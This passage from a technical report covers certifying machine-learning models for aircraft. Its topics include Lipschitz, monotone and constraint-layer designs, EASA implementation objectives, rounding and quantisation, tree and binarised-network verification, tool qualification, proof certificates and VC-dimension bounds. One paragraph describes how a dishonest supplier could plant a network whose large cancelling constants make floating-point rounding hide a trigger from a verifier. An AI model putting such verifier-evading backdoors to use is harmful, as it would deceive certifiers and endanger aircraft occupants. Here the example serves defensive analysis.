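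Tighter bounds have limits too. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that even the best method that bounds one neuron at a time cannot be exact for any ReLU network that computes certain simple functions of several inputs. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) extends this limit to methods that bound several neurons together. It also shows two ways to overcome the limit: adding carefully designed neurons and dividing the input region into pieces. An applicant should therefore use a verifier that splits the problem into cases for the final proof, even if the network was trained using interval bounds.

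### Limiting how fast the output can change

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y

Distances here are Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Suppose a classifier has one output per class and chooses the largest, which leads the second largest by m. If the input moves a distance r, the list of outputs moves at most Lr. The lead shrinks fastest when the top output falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, Lr/√2 each, so it shrinks by at most √2·L·r. The decision cannot change as long as

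r < m / (√2·L).

A lead of 1.4 with L = 1 gives a proved radius of 0.99. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the theorem for other measures of distance. For a model with a single score s, such as the alert model, the radius is |s|/L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of such designs, points out that once the developer knows L, a proof takes one evaluation of the network.

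The difficulty is finding a small enough L. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid limit, but it can be far too high. For the original alert network, the first layer's constant is 2 and the output layer's is √2, so the product is 2.83, but the true constant is 1.41. At d = 1 and v = 8 the score is 5. The product gives a proved radius of 1.77, and the true constant gives 3.54. The nearest input without an alert is 4.24 away.

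Orthogonal matrices solve this problem because they rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. Each layer's constant is then exactly 1, and so is the product of the constants. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training. They use the absolute value on some of the units in place of ReLU. They also proved that a filter acting on one channel of an image can preserve all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign, so their network mixes neighbouring parts of an image by shifting.

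| Data | Weights | Accuracy | Proved at distance 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

This method gives proofs for larger networks than any other in this section, because the number of unstable neurons doesn't matter. The benefit of size is less clear. The best earlier network on ImageNet, which had 86 million weights and used extra generated images, reached 52.3 per cent accuracy with 40.7 per cent proved. Using 23 times as many weights raised the proved share by half a percentage point. At the larger distance of 1, the proved share rose from 14.2 per cent for an earlier network to 22.4 per cent.

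These percentages are not comparable with those for interval training. In a 32 × 32 colour image, a distance of 36/255 allows one colour value to move by 36 levels, or all 3,072 to move by 0.65 of a level. A limit of 2/255 per value allows every value to move by up to two levels, so neither proof implies the other. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 per value, Melis and colleagues report that SortNet, another network with L = 1, beat every ReLU network, with 40.39 per cent proved against 35.84 per cent. At 2/255 it did worse, with 56.94 per cent against 65.08 per cent.

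When a model has few inputs, a limit on L can prove a requirement over a whole region. The alert score changes by at most the change in d plus the change in v. The score is 5 at the centre of the rectangle, and no point in the rectangle is more than 1 away in d or 2 away in v, so the score is at least 2 everywhere in it. A single test has therefore proved the requirement. Hu and colleagues' training keeps the matrices only approximately orthogonal, so an applicant would have to measure the constants of the final matrices, then measure them again after converting the model for the aircraft.

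### Monotone networks

Engineers often know the direction in which an output should move. The alert score should never fall as the closing speed v rises, or rise as the distance d grows. A ReLU never falls when its input rises, so the signs of the weights can guarantee this. Take this network:

h₁ = relu(0.5v − d)
h₂ = relu(v − 2d − 1)
s = h₁ + 0.5h₂ − 0.5

Both hidden neurons have a positive weight on v and a negative weight on d, and both have positive output weights. The score therefore never decreases as v increases and never increases as d increases, so its lowest value in the rectangle is at the corner d = 2, v = 6. There h₁ = 1, h₂ = 1 and s = 1, so the network alerts on every input in the rectangle. If s had been 0 or less, the corner would have been a counterexample, so this check always either proves the property or disproves it.

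Suppose the developer retrains on new data with the same sign restrictions and gets h₁ = relu(0.6v − 1.1d), h₂ = relu(0.9v − 2.2d − 0.5) and s = 0.8h₁ + 0.7h₂ − 0.4. Every weight is different, but the engineer still only has to confirm the signs and evaluate the same corner, where the score is now 1.07. The procedure is the same with ten thousand neurons or twenty inputs. A box with twenty inputs has about a million corners, but the engineer still evaluates only one.

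The simplest version of this design, with positive weights and ordinary ReLUs, can represent only convex functions. These cannot rise and then level off, as the original alert score does at 5. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) dates the method to 1993 and summarises a remedy that Runje and Shankaranarayana published in 2023. The remedy combines ReLU-like functions with their mirror images, which are also non-decreasing but concave.

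*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) instead makes all the weights negative or zero. Each layer then reverses whether the output rises or falls as the input increases, so an even number of layers restores the original direction. Four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function. The rewritten alert network uses the same method, with negative weights on both the input and the output of its outer neuron. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) takes the smallest of several branches, each based on the largest of several linear functions with non-negative weights. In that form, the alert score is min(5, max(−1, v − d − 1)). The paper also proves that this design can approximate monotone functions with bounded slopes.

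These theorems show that a monotone network can represent the right function when that function is monotone in the available inputs. That condition may not have held for Kumar's earthquake models, which could explain why requiring monotonicity reduced their accuracy so much. The theorems don't show that training will find the right weights.

### Output layers that enforce a requirement

A developer can also add a final layer that corrects any output that would break a requirement. Penalising violations during training is easier, but *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) notes that this penalty does not guarantee that the network will meet the requirement in use.

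Suppose a network sets the front and rear braking forces, y₁ and y₂, and their total must never exceed 10. The network proposes 7 and 5, which is 2 too much. A layer called HardNet removes the excess by the shortest route, which takes 1 from each and leaves 6 and 4. For one linear constraint a·y ≤ b on the network's raw output f(x), the layer computes

y = f(x) − a · relu(a·f(x) − b) / ‖a‖².

Both a and b may depend on the input. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) explains that the formula is differentiable, so the network can learn with the layer in place, and that the combination can still approximate any function that obeys the constraint. HardNet can't handle more constraints than outputs. Later designs relax its conditions.

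| Design | Constraints it enforces | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Linear | Independent constraints, no more than there are outputs |
| *CAffNet* (2026) | Linear | Any number |
| *ShardNet* (2026) | One of several linear regions, such as left or right of an obstacle | At least one region is possible for every input |
| HardNet++ | Non-linear | Satisfied to a chosen tolerance, if the constraints are regular enough |

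*Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (2025) adds a second network whose output is always safe, then blends it with the first network's output just enough to meet the constraint. If the safe output for the brakes is zero force, the blend scales forces of 7 and 5 down to 5.83 and 4.17. This adds almost nothing to the running time.

*ShardNet* defines its goal as an output that is safe for every input and every value of the weights, so the proof does not depend on the trained weights. The layer that enforces this is ordinary code that an engineer wrote to meet a stated requirement, so the applicant can trace and test it under DO-178C. The requirement holds even if the rest of the network is completely wrong.

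That is also the main weakness. For the alert model, a layer could raise the score to at least 0.1 whenever d is at most 2 and v is at least 6. This puts the one-line monitor's rule inside the model, and it would work even if the network had learned nothing. An authority would want to know how often the layer changes the network's output. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) warns that the loss of performance is poorly understood when such a layer changes the output a lot. Like the monitor, the layer needs a requirement that someone can write as a formula.

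### What survives retraining

These designs differ in how much evidence the applicant can reuse after training the network again.

| Design | Holds for any weights | To repeat after each training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | Nothing | The whole proof |
| Stable neurons or interval training | Nothing | The whole proof, usually much faster |
| Orthogonal layers | The limit on L | The constants of the final matrices, and one evaluation per input |
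| Monotone network | The direction of each input's effect | The signs, and one corner per requirement |
| Constraint layer | The requirement | Tests of accuracy, and of how often the layer steps in |

An applicant can also prove a property for a range of weights. Suppose retraining may change the weights on v and d in the rewritten alert network to any size between 0.9 and 1.1. The lowest input to the inner neuron is then 0.9 × 6 − 1.1 × 2 = 3.2, so the score is at least 5 − (6 − 3.2) = 2.2 and the requirement holds for every update in that range. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) applies interval bounds to weights in this way. The intervals usually widen from layer to layer, so the permitted range is probably narrow for a deep network.

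### Transformers

Transformers are hard to fit into any of these designs except the last. Attention, their central operation, multiplies parts of the input together, and the slope of a product grows with the size of its factors, so no single L holds for all inputs. Hu and colleagues wanted a network that scales as transformers do, but found no simple way to control attention's constant, so they replaced attention with shifts. *LipShiFT* (2025) also uses shifts in a design based on a vision transformer, and provides robustness proofs at a distance of 36/255.

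*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) keeps attention and uses ReLUs to try to make the verifier's bounds more precise. It covers only encoders, the type of transformer that classifies text, and proves only local robustness.

A constraint layer works with any network in front of it, and *CAffNet* lists transformers as one option. An applicant could therefore guarantee, without analysing a transformer's attention layers, that its braking forces never exceed a limit, but the proof would not show that the braking was appropriate.

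### How much accuracy proofs cost

Critics of these designs say that a proof is not worth the lost accuracy, and results on photographs support this view. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers have exaggerated the loss by tuning their methods badly. They tried 300 settings for each method and benchmark and kept those that no other setting beat on both accuracy and the share of images proved robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, tuning alone raised the accuracy of CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, from 71.5 to 76.8 per cent and its proved share from 54.0 to 59.9 per cent. It raised SABR's accuracy from 79.2 to 82.0 per cent and its proved share from 62.8 to 64.1 per cent.

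At 8/255, tuning improved accuracy but not the proved share, which stayed at about 35 per cent for the best settings of every method. Plain interval training, from 2018, did as well as its successors. Architecture mattered less than one might expect. A wide seven-layer network gave very strong results, but some standard-width and five-layer networks were also among the best.

Kaulen and colleagues chose settings based on results on the test images, as is common practice. When they used separate validation images instead, nearly every result was worse, so published figures overstate what these methods achieve on new data. An applicant could not use test images to choose settings anyway, because EASA treats test data as spoiled once they have influenced the training.

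Tuning also takes a lot of computation. The final proofs for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the best settings unchanged.

All these benchmarks use images, where the loss is probably greatest. For a function with a few measured inputs, the loss may be close to zero, as it is for the rewritten alert network, but there is little published evidence either way. An applicant can measure it by training the same architecture with and without the constraint and comparing the results on data that played no part in developing either version.

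## From frozen weights to software on the target computer

A proof about a trained model covers the function that the verifier read from a file, and most verifiers treat the numbers in that file as exact. The aircraft runs a program that engineers derived from that file, and the program uses rounded arithmetic on a different processor. EASA (2021), in a study with the avionics company Daedalean, called it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold for this program. The difficulty of meeting it depends on the model, because a decision tree does hardly any arithmetic, while a large network may do millions of multiplications for each output.

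### The steps and the objectives attached to them

EASA calls the version that runs on the target computer the inference model. Engineers produce it from the trained model in several steps.

| Step | What changes | EASA objective |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | The weights become constants, and parts that only training needed disappear | IMP-04 |
| Format conversion | The model moves from the training software's own format to an exchange format | IMP-04 |
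| Pruning | Engineers remove weights or units that contribute little | LM-06 |
| Quantisation | Shorter numbers, such as 8-bit integers, replace 32-bit ones | LM-06, or IMP-04 if the effect stays within the tolerance |
| Code generation and compilation | The description becomes source code, then machine instructions | IMP-05 |

Under IMP-01, the applicant sets tolerances for how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. EASA names quantisation among the changes that LM-06 covers, but also lists fixed-point arithmetic among the optimisations that engineers may make during implementation. Where a change belongs depends on whether it affects the model's behaviour or performance. If it does, the applicant takes the model back to the learning phase and verifies the changed version there.

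Pruning can preserve one property and break another. Removing the second neuron from the alert network s = relu(v − d) − relu(v − d − 6) − 1 leaves s = relu(v − d) − 1. The score over the alert rectangle is still at least 3, and the network alerts on exactly the same inputs as before, so no test of the alerts would reveal the change. But the score now reaches 9 at d = 0, v = 10, which breaks the requirement that it never exceed 5.5. The original network met that requirement.

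IMP-06 requires evidence that no step has damaged the model's properties, and EASA expects this evidence to require specific methods, such as formal methods. IMP-07 covers differences between the training computer and the one used for verification, such as different mathematical libraries. It does not apply if the applicant verifies all the properties on the target platform. Under IMP-08, IMP-09 and IMP-10, the applicant repeats the earlier checks of performance, stability and robustness on the inference model. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that the approval does not carry over automatically if the manufacturer later moves the model to a new processor. The applicant then has to work out which objectives to meet again.

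Many of the errors these checks should catch are mundane. *TorchLean* (2026), which describes a system for defining networks in the proof language Lean, lists wrong number types, padding conventions and mismatched data preparation among the common causes of failure. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) gives an example with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. When a window overhangs the edge of an image, the training framework Keras adds padding only on the right and bottom, while PyTorch adds it equally on opposite sides. For a row of three values, 1, 5, 2, and windows of two, Keras outputs 5, 2 and PyTorch outputs 1, 5. A converter that ignores this difference produces a different network, even though the weights are the same.

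### Exact and approximate replication

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) puts a model description between the trained model and the inference model. This file defines every operation and how the operations connect, and omits anything that concerns training. Replication is exact if the two models give the same output, to the last bit, for every test input. It is approximate if the outputs differ by at most ε and the inference model still meets every performance requirement.

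Exact replication needs a far more detailed description than the mathematics alone. Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, define four levels of detail:

- **Level 0** gives the formulas, in ordinary mathematics.
- **Level 1** adds the number formats and what happens when a result does not fit. In 8-bit integers, for example, 127 + 1 is out of range.
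- **Level 2** adds the order of every elementary operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, and (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.
- **Level 3** adds how the compiler and processor carry out each operation. Some processors multiply and add in one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice.

Gauffriau and colleagues read the draft ED-324 standard as requiring exact reproduction. Valot and colleagues think this is too strict. To achieve exact reproduction, the applicant would have to reverse-engineer one version of the training software, which its developers regularly update.

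Their alternative is an error budget. If, on every test input, the trained model's error is at most R − ε and the inference model's output is within ε of the trained model's, then the inference model's error is at most R. Valot and colleagues applied this to a recurrent network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The network's largest error was 0.55 and the limit was 1.0, which left about 0.44 for the implementation. The network also had to explain at least 83 per cent of the variation in the true values. It explained 84.1 per cent, so the implementation could add an error of only 0.008.

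They repeated the exercise for a three-layer network that estimates the loads on an aircraft, where the tightest limit was 0.015. The table shows whether each number format stayed within the limits on the test data.

| Number format | Largest difference, weight model | Weight model | Load model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Pass | Pass |
| 16-bit floating point, standard | 0.003 | Pass | Pass |
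| 16-bit floating point, truncated from 32 bits | 0.02 | Fail | Fail |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Pass | Pass |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Pass | Fail |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | Fail | Fail |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | Fail | Fail |

The 32-bit versions also passed as C code on an embedded PowerPC processor. Many chips that accelerate neural networks use 8-bit integers, which are shorter than any format in the table. An applicant who wants to use such a chip may have to train the network with the rounding already in place, and verify that network instead.

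A budget set in this way protects the performance figures, which are averages or maxima over test data, but it gives less assurance about a property of a whole region. Suppose a proof shows that the trained model's score is at least 3 on the alert rectangle. The inference model's score is then at least 3 − ε, provided that ε limits the difference for every input in the rectangle. Measuring the difference on 4,288 test samples does not establish that limit. Valot and colleagues think the test set may be the wrong basis for checking an implementation, and they leave a sound proof of ε to future work.

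### Formats with one meaning, and code with a known running time

If the verifier and the code generator interpret the same network file differently, the applicant proves a property of one function and installs another. The most widely used exchange format is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which stores a network as a graph of standard operators. Valot and colleagues found that its definitions of some operators lack critical details and that it does not specify what happens when a result is out of range. The definitions also change between versions. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the new edition of the language for stating the properties that verifiers check, ties the meaning of each property to the ONNX version and notes that engineers sometimes fail to record which version they used.

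Gauffriau and colleagues preferred a rival format, NNEF, because it has a nearly complete formal specification and stores the network's structure as readable text, which helps reviewers trace the code back to that structure. They had to add a definition of which operations may run in parallel. This matters if one part of the network runs on a processor and another on a programmable chip, because the two parts follow different development standards.

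Most of the effort has since gone into making ONNX stricter. In January 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) described the working group on a safety-related profile of ONNX as "still embryonic". The group is now called SONNX, and Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Airbus, Thales, ONERA and the French research institute CEA among its members. It also announces two papers from the group in 2026. Eric Jenn of the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry presented the group's first results at a design conference in 2026 (Jenn, in *SONNX*).

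*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the software that accompanies one of the papers, contains two formal specifications of each operator. The abstract specification defines the operator mathematically. The concrete one is a program with C-like data structures, proved to satisfy the abstract one. A tool then extracts C code from the concrete specification. The project covers only some operators, and an ordinary compiler still translates the C code. Critical Software suggests that engineers test faster implementations against the verified code.

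Ordinary deployment software is also a problem because it assigns work to processors while running and may adjust the model as it goes. Gauffriau and colleagues consider this unacceptable for highly critical functions. According to De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems*, certification requires code that reviewers can trace to the model and a tight limit on the worst-case execution time. ACETONE, a generator from the same research group, turns a network description into plain C with a fixed memory layout and a fixed order of operations. Valot and colleagues used it for the load model, and the generated code's output stayed within 0.0000007 of the trained model's on the test data. No generator they considered could handle the recurrent network, so they rebuilt it by hand in SCADE,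 a design tool for safety-critical software.

Execution time also depends on the model family. An ensemble of 200 trees of depth 10 makes at most 2,000 comparisons and about 200 additions, while the collision avoidance networks with 13,000 weights need about 13,000 multiplications. But if its trees are full, the ensemble stores over 400,000 numbers, and the path through them depends on the input, so an analyst may have to assume slow memory access at almost every step. A network reads its weights in the same order every time, so its running time is easier to predict on a simple processor. This advantage is smaller on graphics processors, and EASA says these processors need their own guidance because parallel tasks can delay one another in complex ways.

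The aviation company Xwing avoids these questions by testing the finished product. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, convert a runway detector with standard optimising software and accept that the conversion may quantise the weights. They argue that this is harmless because the conversion is deterministic and they compute the final performance figures on the converted model. This argument works for statistical evidence but not for a proof, because a deterministic converter can make the same mistake every time.

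### How rounding defeats a proof

Rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the margin of a proof. In the alert network, four subtractions with 32-bit numbers produce a combined error of less than 0.000003 over the rectangle. The proved minimum score is 3, about a million times larger.

The following network has a large constant that cancels:

s = relu(v − d + 134,217,728) − 134,217,728 − 1

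In exact arithmetic, s equals v − d − 1, so it is at least 3 throughout the rectangle, and an exact verifier will prove the alert requirement. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 134 million are 16 apart. At d = 1 and v = 8, the computer adds 7 to the constant and rounds the result back to the constant. The score is then −1, so the pilot gets no alert.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network, but a dishonest supplier could build one. Dániel Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that large weights can also make a verifier's arithmetic drop a term, and used this to hide a trigger from a verifier that was complete in theory.

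Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in the same year that normally trained networks are vulnerable too. They changed the brightness of an image until a verifier could only just prove that small changes would not alter the network's decision. They then searched among those small changes and found images that the real program misclassified. The proof was correct for exact arithmetic, but the program used 32-bit numbers.

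One remedy is to accept the proof only if the score exceeds zero by more than a calculated bound on the rounding error for all inputs in the region. The verifier must also round its own lower bounds down and its upper bounds up. For a Gaussian kernel machine, the calculation includes the error in the exponential function, which software approximates. If each exponential is wrong by at most δ, the score is wrong by at most δ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, plus the error from adding the terms.

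Another remedy is to verify the C code itself, including its rounding, but this is still difficult. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight general software verifiers on 912 problems about neural network code. On average, they solved about 11 per cent and gave wrong answers on about 3 per cent.

### Quantised and binarised networks

Adding integers in any order gives the same total as long as no result overflows, so two computers can easily agree to the last bit. The applicant can then verify the quantised network that will fly.

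Exact verification of that network is harder, however, because rounding to 8 bits turns each ReLU unit's output into a staircase with up to 256 steps, so splitting the unit into two linear cases is no longer enough. Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved in 2021 that verifying quantised networks bit for bit is PSPACE-hard when the property is also a formula about bits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers think that some of them are much harder than any in NP. The result relies on numbers whose length can grow enormously with the size of the problem. If every number has 8 bits, running the network on an offending input is enough to confirm the violation, so the question stays in NP.

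An engineer also cannot test a network at one precision and assume that a higher precision is safer. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner found in 2020 that a network's decision can be robust at one precision, fragile at a higher one, and robust again above that.

The engineer can avoid the exact problem if the margin is large. Suppose the alert network receives d and v as 8-bit numbers, with 255 steps between 0 and 10. Rounding changes each input by at most 0.02 and the score by at most 0.04, so the score over the rectangle is still at least 2.96.

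Binarised networks take quantisation to its limit, with every weight and every unit's output equal to +1 or −1. Nina Narodytska and colleagues showed in 2018 how to turn such a network into a logical formula. Take a unit with inputs a, b and c and weights +1, +1 and −1, which outputs +1 when a + b − c is positive. That happens when at least two of "a is +1", "b is +1" and "c is −1" are true. Writing A, B and C for "a is +1", "b is +1" and "c is +1", the condition is

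(A or B) and (A or not C) and (B or not C).

The verifier does this for every unit, adds the region and a violation of the property, and uses a satisfiability solver to check whether the combined formula can be true. The check involves no rounding, so a finding that the formula cannot be true is exact. Units with hundreds of inputs need many extra variables to count the agreements, and size remains the obstacle.

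### Trees need comparisons and one sum

A tree compares inputs with thresholds, and a comparison involves no rounding if both numbers are in the same format. Quantising the thresholds can also leave the tree's output unchanged. For example, if a sensor reports distance as a whole number of centimetres, the test "d ≤ 103.4" gives the same answer as "d ≤ 103" for every possible reading. This does not work for a network's weights, because each weight multiplies the input.

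The sensor's resolution also determines which leaves a reading can reach. The faulty leaf in the alert tree covers distances between 1.03 and 1.07. If the sensor reports distances only in steps of 0.1, no reading can reach that leaf. A verifier that works with real numbers would report a counterexample that the aircraft could never encounter.

An ensemble adds up its leaf values, and the engineer can make that sum exact too by storing the values as integers. The three alert trees have leaf values of ±1, ±0.5 and ±0.6, which become ±10, ±5 and ±6 when stored in tenths, and the minimum score over the rectangle is exactly 9 tenths. If the leaf values in an ensemble of a hundred trees need rounding to the nearest 0.001, the total changes by at most 0.05, and the applicant can rerun the proof on the rounded version.

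Conversion can still go wrong at the thresholds. The scikit-learn library sends an input left if it is at most the threshold, while XGBoost does so only if it is below the threshold. The difference almost never matters with real-valued inputs, but whole-number readings often equal a threshold. A converter that mixes up the two rules sends those readings down the wrong branch.

### What code coverage shows

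Suppose a programmer writes the alert network as a loop that computes each neuron's total and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The single test d = 1, v = 6 gives totals of 5 and −1, so it runs every statement and takes the loop's only decision both ways. The same test can also fully cover a network with the wrong weights, so full coverage doesn't show that the weights, which determine the network's behaviour, are correct.

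Coverage is more useful on a single tree written as nested if-statements. The 861 grid tests that missed the faulty leaf never ran the statement that returns its score, so a coverage tool would list that statement as not run. The engineer would then have to look for a requirement that calls for no alert there, and none exists. Statement coverage, which level C requires, is enough to find the leaf.

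Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, examined what DO-178C requires of a neural network at level D, the lowest level with any objectives. They write ordinary requirements for the function as a whole and treat the trained network as the low-level requirements, from which programmers write the code. Model-based development in aviation already allows something similar. The objectives on low-level requirements and structural coverage do not apply at level D, so an applicant does not have to trace each weight to a purpose or judge whether tests cover what the weights express, which nobody can do. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that an applicant can use standard methods to meet every objective that applies.

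This approach works at level D because that level requires so little. It is harder to use at level C, where low-level requirements must be accurate, consistent and traceable. A small tree might still pass, because each path from the root to a leaf can be read as a requirement, such as "if d is at most 3 and v is above 5, add 1", that an engineer can review and write a test for.

The same contrast arises if the weights are stored outside the program. DO-178C lets developers keep settings in a separate parameter data file, but they must verify all the behaviour that results from its contents. Dmitriev and colleagues think this is practical for small, simple sets of parameters and impossible for large networks. A table of fifty leaves would be small.

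### Trust in the verifier

An authority that accepts a proof also relies on the program that produced it. DO-178C requires the developer to qualify a tool that replaces, reduces or automates a required step if nobody checks the tool's output. The companion document DO-330 sets out how to do this at five qualification levels, of which level 1 is the strictest.

| What the tool does | Example | Qualification level for software at level C | At level D |
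|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | Code generator | 3 | 4 |
| Checks the software, and the applicant drops other work because of the result | Network verifier that replaces robustness tests | 5 | 5 |
| Only checks the software | Coverage tool | 5 | 5 |

Verifiers therefore face the lightest requirements. At level 5, the applicant states what the tool must do and tests that it does so, without examining how it works. This seems weak for a network verifier, because its errors are rare and depend on the network. The 2026 competition's winner gave one wrong answer while solving more than 3,000 problems, and a qualification test with fifty problems would probably have missed it. DO-330 also lets the applicant decide what the tool must do, so if the applicant's statement omitted rounding, a tool could pass despite the errors that Jia and Rinard found.

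An applicant can reduce what the authority has to trust by submitting a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. In the alert network's certificate, the entry for the unstable neuron's "off" state has to rule out a violation, which would need

v ≥ 6, d ≤ 2 and v − d − 1 ≤ 0.

The entry lists a multiplier of 1 for each inequality. The first two then add up to v − d ≥ 4, which contradicts the third. The checker only needs to add, multiply and compare, which it can do with exact fractions. By Farkas's lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, so every case that a ReLU verifier closes can have an entry like this.

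Omri Isac and colleagues added certificates of this kind to the verifier Marabou in 2022. On the collision avoidance networks, Marabou could produce them in almost all cases with little extra running time. In 2025, Remi Desmartin and colleagues published a checker for these certificates, written in the proof system Imandra, and proved that it never accepts a false certificate. It uses exact arithmetic and is slower than Marabou's own checker. An applicant could qualify such a checker and leave the much larger verifier unqualified, because the checker checks the verifier's output.

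Binarised networks can be verified with satisfiability solvers, which have produced checkable proofs for years. For trees, a certificate can be the list of boxes that the search closed, with the lowest score in each. The checker confirms that the boxes cover the region and recomputes the scores. This is simple for a single tree, but for a large ensemble the list can be as long as the search that produced it.

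Certificates leave a gap between the network in the proof and the program on the aircraft. *TorchLean* tries to narrow it by using one definition of the network, written in Lean, to run the model, state its properties and check the certificates. The fast arithmetic routines remain outside the proof, and *TorchLean* labels them as trusted interfaces. To connect the proof to the machine code, an applicant using it would still need either the SONNX project's verified operators or a rounding margin and tests on the target computer.

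## Statistical evidence for each model family

Proofs, certificates and rounding margins all need a requirement written as a formula, and nobody has a formula for "find the runway in this image". An applicant can still collect runway images, have people mark the runway in each one, and count the model's errors. Those counts can give a statistical upper bound on how often the model will fail on new images from the same source, but they can't predict which images it will fail on.

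Tasks that rely on camera images usually require a neural network, since trees and kernel machines handle such images badly. In *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features*, Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2022) write that networks do exceptionally well on images, time series and language but need a great deal of data, while trees suit mixed, unorganised data and need only small samples. They add that networks do better on new data than classical theory can explain. Statistical theory is therefore weakest for neural networks, even though they depend on it more than the other model families do.

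### Generalisation bounds and VC dimension

EASA's objective LM-04 asks the applicant for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap is the difference between the model's error rate on the development data and its error rate in service. A bound on it has the form

P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a model that errs on 2 per cent of its training examples will err on less than 3 per cent of new ones, with 95 per cent confidence. This confidence level means that if many developers each collected their own training data, the gap between the error rates on training and new examples would stay below 0.01 for more than 95 per cent of them. Under LM-14, the applicant checks the stated bound against the test data and records the result.

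EASA gives an example of a bound that depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of a model's flexibility. For a yes-or-no model, the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the model can label in every possible way by changing its weights. If a model can fit any labels, even random ones, its fit to the training data is not evidence that it will perform well on new data.

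A linear classifier with k inputs has VC dimension k + 1. With two inputs, the dimension is 3 because a straight line can produce all eight possible labellings of the corners of a triangle, but any four points have at least one labelling that no line can produce. For example, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

Leboeuf and colleagues found that the VC dimension of a tree with a single test on one of k inputs is exactly the largest d for which the binomial coefficient "d choose d/2" (rounding d/2 down) is at most 2k. The dimension is 3 for the two alert inputs and 12 for 784 pixels, compared with 785 for a linear classifier on those pixels. For a tree with M leaves, they prove that the dimension grows no faster than M·log(Mk). It is at least M, because the tree can put M points in separate leaves and label each leaf freely.

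Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with W weights and L layers lies between constant multiples of WL·log(W/L) and WL·log W. The collision avoidance networks have about 13,000 weights and seven layers, so WL is about 91,000 before the logarithmic factor.

A Gaussian kernel machine has infinite VC dimension if the developer can choose any γ. When γ is large enough, each support vector forms its own narrow bump, so the machine can fit any labels on any number of points. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) suggests bounds for such models that depend on how much the trained model changes when its training data change.

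Support vector machines also allow a simpler estimate of error. Suppose the developer leaves out one example at a time, retrains, and tests the new machine on the missing example. Leaving out an example that is not a support vector does not change the machine, which already classified that example correctly, so mistakes can occur only on support vectors. With 200 support vectors among 10,000 examples, the error rate in this test is therefore at most 2 per cent. That rate estimates the average error of machines trained this way.

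### What the printed bound gives

The bound that EASA prints, for n training examples and VC dimension d, is

gap < √((d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n).

The table applies it at 95 per cent confidence.

| Model | VC dimension | Gap, 10,000 examples | Gap, 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two inputs | 3 | 0.054 | 0.007 |
| Tree with 50 leaves | At least 50 | 0.17 or more | 0.023 or more |
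| Small ReLU network | About 100,000 | No bound | 0.55 |
| Gaussian kernel machine, any γ | Infinite | No bound | No bound |

A gap of 0.55 is useless because a model that made no errors in training could still be wrong more than half the time. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 405,000 examples for the linear classifier and 12 billion for the network. A common textbook version of the bound has larger constants and gives gaps of 0.058 for the linear classifier and 0.63 for the network, compared with 0.054 and 0.55 from EASA's version, so an applicant would need to justify the version it used.

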